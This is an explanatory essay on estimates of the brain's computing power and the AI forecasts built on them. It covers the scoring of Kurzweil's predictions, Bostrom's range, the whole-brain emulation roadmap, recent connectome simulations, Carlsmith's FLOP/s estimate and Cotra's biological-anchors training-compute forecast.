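Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86% of his predictions have come true. The number comes from his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which covers 147 predictions he made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

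In an earlier self-assessment, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions in the same book. He rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%. The count differed for the same text, so the score depends partly on how the grader divides a paragraph into separate claims.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, publicised the 86% figure in an article where he pointed readers to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. The engineer who had criticised the curves went through that list and found that 7% of the predictions were correct.

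Much of the gap between the 86% and 7% scores comes from their covering different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded one book's predictions for 2009, while the Wikipedia list draws on several books and covers several decades. He was also grading himself, and he gave credit for near misses. Strictness matters a great deal too, because many of his predictions make several claims at once. On one set, a lenient grader gave him over 50%, but one who required every part to be right would have given him 10 to 20%. A fair score for the 2009 predictions is probably well below 86%.

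A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, who had graded an earlier set of his predictions, thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software, including speech recognition and live translation. This is awkward for his method, because hardware was supposed to be easy to extrapolate and critics had doubted his software predictions.

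### Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure is Moravec's estimate from the retina. The upper figure is Bostrom's version of the synapse calculation and assumes that a computer must simulate every neuron individually.

He thought the true value could not be much above the top of the range but might be far below it. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need all that repetition. He also expected more redundancy in the cortex than in the retina, because the retina detects edges, a basic task that evolution would strongly favor doing efficiently. Sandberg's comments on Moravec's paper, from the same year, supported the opposite conclusion.

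Bostrom noticed a problem with the low figure. Before anyone could write Moravec's efficient programs, they would have to learn what each group of neurons does, perhaps by building a whole artificial brain and studying it. In that case, the programs would reduce the computing power needed only after human-level AI already existed.

The fastest computer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months:

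| Requirement | Bostrom's date | When a supercomputer reached it on Linpack |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations per second | 2004–2008 | 2005 (BlueGene/L) |
| 10¹⁷ operations per second | 2015–2024 | 2018 (Summit) |

Both forecasts were right. He added that these would be the world's best machines, and that AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for comparable ones.

His plan for the software was to copy the brain's methods of learning. He made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand them well enough by about 2012. He was optimistic because the cortex seems to be general-purpose tissue that organises itself. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part began to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille.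 If the cortex starts out this flexible, scientists might need to find only two or three learning rules and a suitable starting structure, and the rest could come from experience.

The general idea of one flexible network that learns from experience held up well, but the neuroscience turned out not to be necessary. The learning rule that succeeded was backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly. AlexNet's developers later used it to train about 650,000 artificial neurons, and it still trains the largest language models.

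In later postscripts, Bostrom followed Blue Brain, a project that a Swiss institute and IBM started in 2005 to copy the brain in much finer detail. It aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the cortex in two to three years, on a computer that did 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hundred times the top of his own range and close to Kurzweil's figure for copying a person. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The Blue Brain team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015, and the project closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a whole brain.

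### The 2008 emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Emulation would begin with scanning a preserved brain in enough detail to show every connection. Software would turn the images into a model of the neurons and synapses, and a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

Emulating a brain would require only a complete list of its parts and rules for how each part affects its neighbours, not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Similarly, programs that run old video games on new computers copy what the original chips did to stored information without simulating the electric currents inside them.

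This works for computers because the currents can vary slightly without changing the stored bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and emulation depends on the brain having it too. There must be a level of detail below which the brain's activity matters only through a few overall quantities that the model can track. Emulation is impossible without such a level, and how detailed the level is determines how much computing power emulation needs.

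The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need a level of detail between the fourth and sixth levels, although two thought even finer detail might be necessary at first.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computers, $1 million |
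|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | The same, plus the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

The computing power a model needs is the number of things it tracks, multiplied by the operations each update takes and the number of updates per second. A spiking model has 10¹⁵ connections and updates each one a thousand times per second, with 10 operations per update. An electrophysiological model has 10¹⁵ sections of neuron, but each update takes 1,000 operations, and updates are ten times as frequent because voltages change quickly. The metabolic model divides the neurons into ten times as many sections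 and tracks a hundred chemicals in each, which multiplies the total by a thousand.

The roadmap's inputs for the spiking model multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in its table. Sandberg and Bostrom call the entries order-of-magnitude estimates and note that a tenfold error shifts the date by only about five years.

Memory requirements grow much more slowly than processing requirements, because a computer stores one voltage for each section of a neuron but recalculates it 10,000 times every second. The roadmap therefore projects that $1 million would buy enough memory for an electrophysiological model by 2019, decades before it would buy enough processing power at the rate ordinary computers are improving.

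An earlier simulation allows a rough check on the electrophysiological figure. In 2006 researchers simulated 22 million neurons, each divided into six sections, with 11 billion synapses. An IBM computer with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, or 6 × 10²¹ for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses. The roadmap's figure of 10²² is close to this, though a more realistic simulation would need more than six sections per neuron.

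The roadmap labels its supercomputer dates as dates for a $1 million machine, but they start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. They make more sense as dates for the most powerful computer in the world. Read that way, the forecast of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 was three years early, since Frontier reached that speed in 2022. A million dollars still doesn't buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It buys about 33 H100 chips at about $30,000 each, which together do 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

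### Wiring maps and simulations in 2025 and 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for automated scanning. They also thought researchers already had enough computing power to simulate an insect brain. By their figures, simulating a fruit fly's 50 million synapses at the spiking level would take about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which a good desktop computer could reach in 2008. Simulating them at the electrophysiological level would take 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half of Roadrunner's speed.

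The FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of a fly's brain in 2024, covering about 139,000 neurons. Neural networks traced most of the cells in electron microscope images of thousands of thin slices, and people then spent roughly 33 person-years correcting the mistakes. In 2025 another group released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a spiking model of the fly's whole brain, which a laptop can run. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. This is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as electrically identical and estimates connection strength by counting synapses. The model is still far from an emulation, because it doesn't learn and it leaves out many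 of the chemicals that change how a fly's neurons behave when it is hungry, asleep or alarmed. Most of the information needed to add these features doesn't show in a microscope image of dead tissue, and a faster computer can't supply it.

The maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and the images take up 1,600 terabytes. A whole mouse brain is around 500 times as large. Checking its 70 million neurons at FlyWire's rate would take more than 16,000 person-years, although better tracing software should reduce that. Images of a human brain with as much data per cubic millimetre as MICrONS's would fill about 2.4 billion terabytes, in line with the roadmap's estimate of a billion.

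Simulations can be much larger than the maps, because researchers can invent the missing wiring. In 2005 Izhikevich's simulation of 10¹¹ neurons took 50 days on 27 processors to calculate one second of activity. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described a spiking simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors. They based its large-scale connections on brain scans of living people, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. The simulation reproduced patterns of blood oxygen that scanners measure in a resting brain, and it could respond to simple visual input, but it could not talk, plan or recall life experiences.

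In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented the most detailed of the large simulations, a model of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was divided into many sections, and Fugaku took about 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity. The 2006 simulation had more than twice as many neurons but fewer than half as many synapses, and it ran nearly 200 times slower. Hardware had plainly been a limit at this level of detail. But the team had to fill in most of the wiring from statistics about types of neuron, so the model is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

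For some time, computing power has not been the main obstacle to emulating a brain at the spiking level. A fly-sized model has been affordable since 2008, and a human-sized one now runs without producing anything like human behaviour. Kurzweil and Bostrom expected neuroscientists to provide the software at about the time the hardware was ready, but they are still far from doing so.

If emulation needs electrophysiological detail, hardware also remains a serious obstacle. Even at its Linpack speed, LineShine is about 4,500 times too slow to emulate a human brain at that level. The gap is probably larger in practice, because a brain simulation constantly fetches data from memory, and LineShine is a hundred times slower at that kind of work. The top supercomputer score has risen about fivefold since Fugaku in 2020. If that pace continues, the world's fastest machine will reach 10²² FLOP/s in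 the late 2050s, about 25 years after the roadmap's date.

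## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom showed how steeply the computing power needed to simulate a brain rises with the level of detail, but they could not say how much detail thinking depends on. Joseph Carlsmith took up that question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

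### What the figure measures

Carlsmith set out to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and writing perfect answers within six hours. The computer does not have to be conscious. He assumes that it has the right software, enough memory and fast enough internal connections, and he does not discuss how hard it would be to create the software.

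A sufficient amount of computing power may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have seen is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. For the same reason, he avoids calling any number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The word could mean the minimum for any program or the minimum for a program that works in a brain-like way, and the two might differ enormously.

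### Adding up the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's own machinery. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He budgets for three kinds of process:

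total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signals

Standard signalling begins when spikes arrive at synapses, at a rate of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. The basic synapse estimate counts one operation per spike. Carlsmith's high estimate counts 100, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for complications such as randomness in whether a spike releases its chemical signal. The chance of release is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. The estimate for this part of signalling is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

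The neuron must then combine its inputs and either fire or not. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second to make it fire at the right moment. These two effects roughly cancel, so the computing power needed for this step depends on the model of the neuron.

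| Model of one neuron | Operations | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, as in AI systems | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the cell membrane | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation | 2 × 10⁷ per millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |
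| The detailed simulation itself | Perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic model of the neuron, already includes more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 10¹⁷ as his high estimate. Simpler models predict real neurons fairly well. When researchers injected a varying current into cells in a dish, these models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. This evidence is limited because current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, and the dispute about complexity is mostly about dendrites.

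Better evidence for simplicity comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons produce a rhythm that controls the muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. So a program can do the circuit's job without copying each cell's properties exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models still can't reproduce the circuit's smooth changes from one mode of operation to another.

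Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, need perhaps three to five operations per update. Learning by backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. This might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

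Some of the physical changes behind learning are also rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But nobody knows how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts this among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so an estimate of the computing power needed for learning would be much larger if it were based on channels.

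Carlsmith adds nothing for other signals, so his total stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He admits he did not derive the two ends of that range independently. He started with one operation per spike and then checked how many complications another factor of 100 would cover.

### A deep network to imitate one neuron

Dendrites can generate their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Two inputs that arrive close together may also have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

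Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, argued that dendrites could add only a limited amount of computation, because they branch like a tree and each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 operations, and a final nonlinear step, which turns the sum into an output, takes about 10 more. If the dendrites first combine the inputs in ten groups of 100, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 operations. Even a nonlinear step for every input would multiply the total by only about 11.

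Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It assumes that the program already performs computation for every input at every moment, whereas his own estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike a second, gets about one spike per millisecond. If the program also has to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the computation required could rise a hundredfold or more.

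The most serious evidence that modeling a neuron takes a lot of computing power came from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London in 2020. They trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. The need for a deep network therefore seems to come from what those receptors do in the dendrites.

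Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range. He calls the result suggestive but gives it limited weight, because it came from a single study, not yet published at the time, and a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Beniaguev's team also required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes, and the brain's tasks may not need such precision.

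He also points out that something hard to predict isn't necessarily good at computing. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a single living neuron a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Open Philanthropy also consulted, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

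Carlsmith's guess about a smaller network was a good one. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the original network. If each number requires two operations per millisecond, a whole brain of these models would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier figure but still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range. The simulated neuron was also from a rat, and in 2024 Beniaguev and colleagues reported that human cortical neurons are harder for networks to imitate. Dendrites probably justify an upper estimate nearer 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s than 10¹⁷, but the case for 10²¹ is much weaker than it was in 2020.

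### Chemical signals, glial cells and firing rates

Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. These signals help to control alertness, mood and learning. Carlsmith expects them to take little computing power to model because most are slow, affect many cells at once and occur rarely. A neuron that makes the hormone oxytocin, for example, releases one packet of it every few seconds. If every neuron in the brain released packets at that rate and each packet took 1,000 operations to model, the total would be only about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This approach could underestimate the computing power needed if a slow process depends on many quantities inside the cell that a program would have to keep updating. Marder warned Carlsmith that slow and fast processes in the nervous system interact, and that neuroscientists separate them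 partly for convenience.

Glial cells are the brain's other main type of cell. There is about one for every neuron, according to better counts than those behind the old textbook figure of ten. If modelling a glial cell took as much computing power as modelling a neuron, including them would at most double the total, a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Glial cells also use little energy, about 3% as much as a neuron by one estimate. But they do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track whether the fish's actions are failing and prompt it to change its behaviour. One human astrocyte may contact around two million synapses, so modelling glial cells could take more computing power than their number suggests.

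Carlsmith gives weaker reasons for leaving out electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one neuron to another. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists give them little attention. A program might have to update each one every millisecond, a thousand times as often as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second. Electrical synapses would then add little to the estimate only if they were more than a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones.

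Carlsmith's high estimate would rise tenfold, to 10¹⁸, if neurons average 10 spikes per second instead of 1, which he doubts. Lennie calculated that an average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the entire body uses. Electrodes also tend to miss quiet cells, which by one estimate make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

All these corrections would raise the answer, but Carlsmith thinks the reasons for a lower one are stronger. He imagines using the same method on a V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way. About ten variables can often describe the activity of a local network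 of thousands of neurons, which fits Bostrom's suggestion that much of the brain's signalling is redundant. A program might therefore need to track only those ten variables instead of every neuron in the network.

### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, takes the computing power a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Moravec's figure of 10⁹ operations per second covered only detecting edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash doesn't appear.

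Newer programs are designed to predict the retina's output, the spikes in the optic nerve. A network that Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells reached a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 between the cells' responses to repeated images. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, or 10¹³ for a human retina with a million fibres. A network for primate cells by Eleanor Batty and colleagues would need about 10¹⁴ for a whole retina. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy use or synapses, so the two networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

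These figures suggest that the mechanistic range may be too low, but Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence. The salamander estimate assumes that 2,500 cells share most of one network. With 5 to 15 cells, as in a typical experiment, the computation per cell is about 200 times higher, and he had no clear basis for choosing a number of cells. The networks may also be much bigger than necessary, since nobody had tried hard to make them small.

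Evidence from the visual cortex suggests the opposite. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person who has practised the task. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain's work the network does. If it does a thousandth of the work of the visual areas, and those areas are a tenth of the brain, the whole brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the whole brain needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, recognising objects would take only a ten-millionth of its computing power.

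Both fractions in that example are invented and would be hard to measure. Networks of this kind resemble the visual cortex to some extent, and their internal activity can predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of some of its neurons. But the same tissue does much else; in mice, for example, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements. When Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in that area in monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith concludes only that his main range is probably not far too low.

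### The limit set by 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics restricts how much computing that can pay for. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

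20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, using an energy per bit less than half of Carlsmith's. The difference matters little here because the result is only an upper limit.

Converting erased bits into FLOP/s requires another assumption, that everything the brain does that is worth one FLOP erases at least one bit. If so, the brain can't be doing more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s worth of work. Ordinary computers discard information at almost every step. When a chip adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, for instance, the two numbers can't be recovered from it. But a machine could in principle avoid erasing anything by making every step reversible. Natural processes, such as water splashing in a glass, can also use little energy but take a great deal of computation to simulate. Carlsmith therefore doesn't consider the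 argument conclusive, though he thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more FLOP/s than the limit. Several, but not all, of the experts he spoke to were quite confident of this.

The brain probably operates far below the ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second, close to Carlsmith's main range, although bits and FLOPs measure different things. But the machinery that assembles proteins in living cells uses only about ten times the minimum, so biology alone doesn't explain why neurons would be so inefficient.

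### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend more effort moving data than calculating with it, and the same may be true of the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, published in 2015, compares the two on this basis. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. In the test, a computer explores a huge random network by following its links outward from a starting point, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. A spike crossing a synapse is treated as one link:

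1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Sequoia, the American supercomputer that held the record in 2014, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, which was already within the range. AI Impacts estimated that matching a brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. It expected the price to fall tenfold every four years and to drop below $100 an hour in seven to thirteen years, between 2022 and 2028.

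The price has fallen more slowly than that. In November 2025 Nvidia set a record of 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS with 8,192 H100 chips, which rent for roughly $2 to $3 an hour each. On that machine, matching the low estimate for the brain would still cost around $900 an hour.

AI Impacts converted its result into FLOP/s using the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s on a few existing computers, about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion works only if the brain balances communication and calculation as a supercomputer does, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The method multiplies the same synapses by the same firing rates as the synapse sum, although AI Impacts presents it as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. Carlsmith mentions the approach to encourage further work and did not check the numbers.

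### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, but gives no probabilities for either end in his headline conclusions. His median estimate for one type of brain model is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

These probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgments rather than experimental results, and someone who trusted the dendrite research more could reach quite different odds. Carlsmith found that experts often differed in where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the complexity of living cells and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be ignored. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons,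 told him that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. Carlsmith leans towards the first group, and warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

His central claim would also be easier to confirm than to refute. A program that did everything a person can do on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would prove it correct, but however many programs failed, a better one might still succeed. Coefficient Giving still publishes the 2020 figures unchanged, with a note that some of the content may be out of date.

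### The estimate and a current AI chip

Nvidia's B200, a chip that data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough for synapses, the peak is 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Real programs run slower than this, and Meta reported reaching 38 to 43% of peak speed when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on H100 chips. At 40%, a B200 would do about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit, so one chip roughly matches Carlsmith's central figure.

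A B200 has far too little memory, about 180 gigabytes. Storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one byte each would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or roughly 560 to 5,600 chips. The program would also have to fetch a synapse's strength each time a spike arrived. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second, but it reads at least 32 bytes at a time, even if the program needs only one. Keeping up with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second would therefore take 40 to 4,000 chips. A program that stored its knowledge more compactly than the brain does could run on fewer chips.

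If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one B200 chip has the computing power for any mental task a person can do. If 10¹⁷ is needed, it would take 50 to 100 chips, which many companies could afford. If 10²¹ is needed, it would take more than half a million, about as many as the largest data centres could supply. The comparison does not show that a suitable program exists, or that one chip could hold it. It also leaves out the computing needed to train the program, which Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to estimate.

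## Ajeya Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run a program as capable as a person. Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train one. Carlsmith's central figure implies that ten V100 chips, costing about $100,000, could run such a program in 2020. That price couldn't explain why human-level AI did not exist, though the price of training might.

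Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), tries to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It would raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then projects when somebody could afford that many.

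### The six anchors

Cotra starts each estimate of training compute from a biological quantity, which she calls an anchor. She didn't know which biological process machine training most resembles, so she used six anchors and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Resembles a child growing up, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
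| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Repeats the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

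The weights add up to 90%. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The medians span thirteen powers of ten, and each has a wide distribution around it. A range this large fits almost any outcome, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain from Carlsmith and allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

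10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought a machine would need far more, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000, a number she calls somewhat arbitrary. Existing models learned from much more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 3,000 years. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like.

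Cotra suspected that even 10²⁷ FLOP was too low. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, at a cost of around $1 million. If a somewhat larger run could produce transformative AI, she reasoned, a rich company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. She was assuming that companies would have recognised the opportunity, but in 2020 few believed that simply training larger networks would lead to anything so valuable.

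### A neural-network anchor worked through

The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. They treat the future system as a much larger version of the networks of 2020 and build up its training compute from three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

For the first quantity, Cotra used 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. She based this partly on how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts. In *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, reveals little about the learning algorithms of 2020. Schneider-Joseph argues that the same comparisons would have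 given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

The number of samples depends on how many parameters the network has. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they play roughly the part of synapses. In typical networks each parameter took part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network ran, and Cotra assumed that a system working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Together these give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30:

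10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters

Larger networks need more samples. From experiments on much smaller ones, Cotra estimated that a network with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8:

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples

The remaining quantity is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word finds out in about a second. A model learning to manage a research project might have to work for months first. The medium-horizon anchor covers everything from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a middle value of 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds:

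10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

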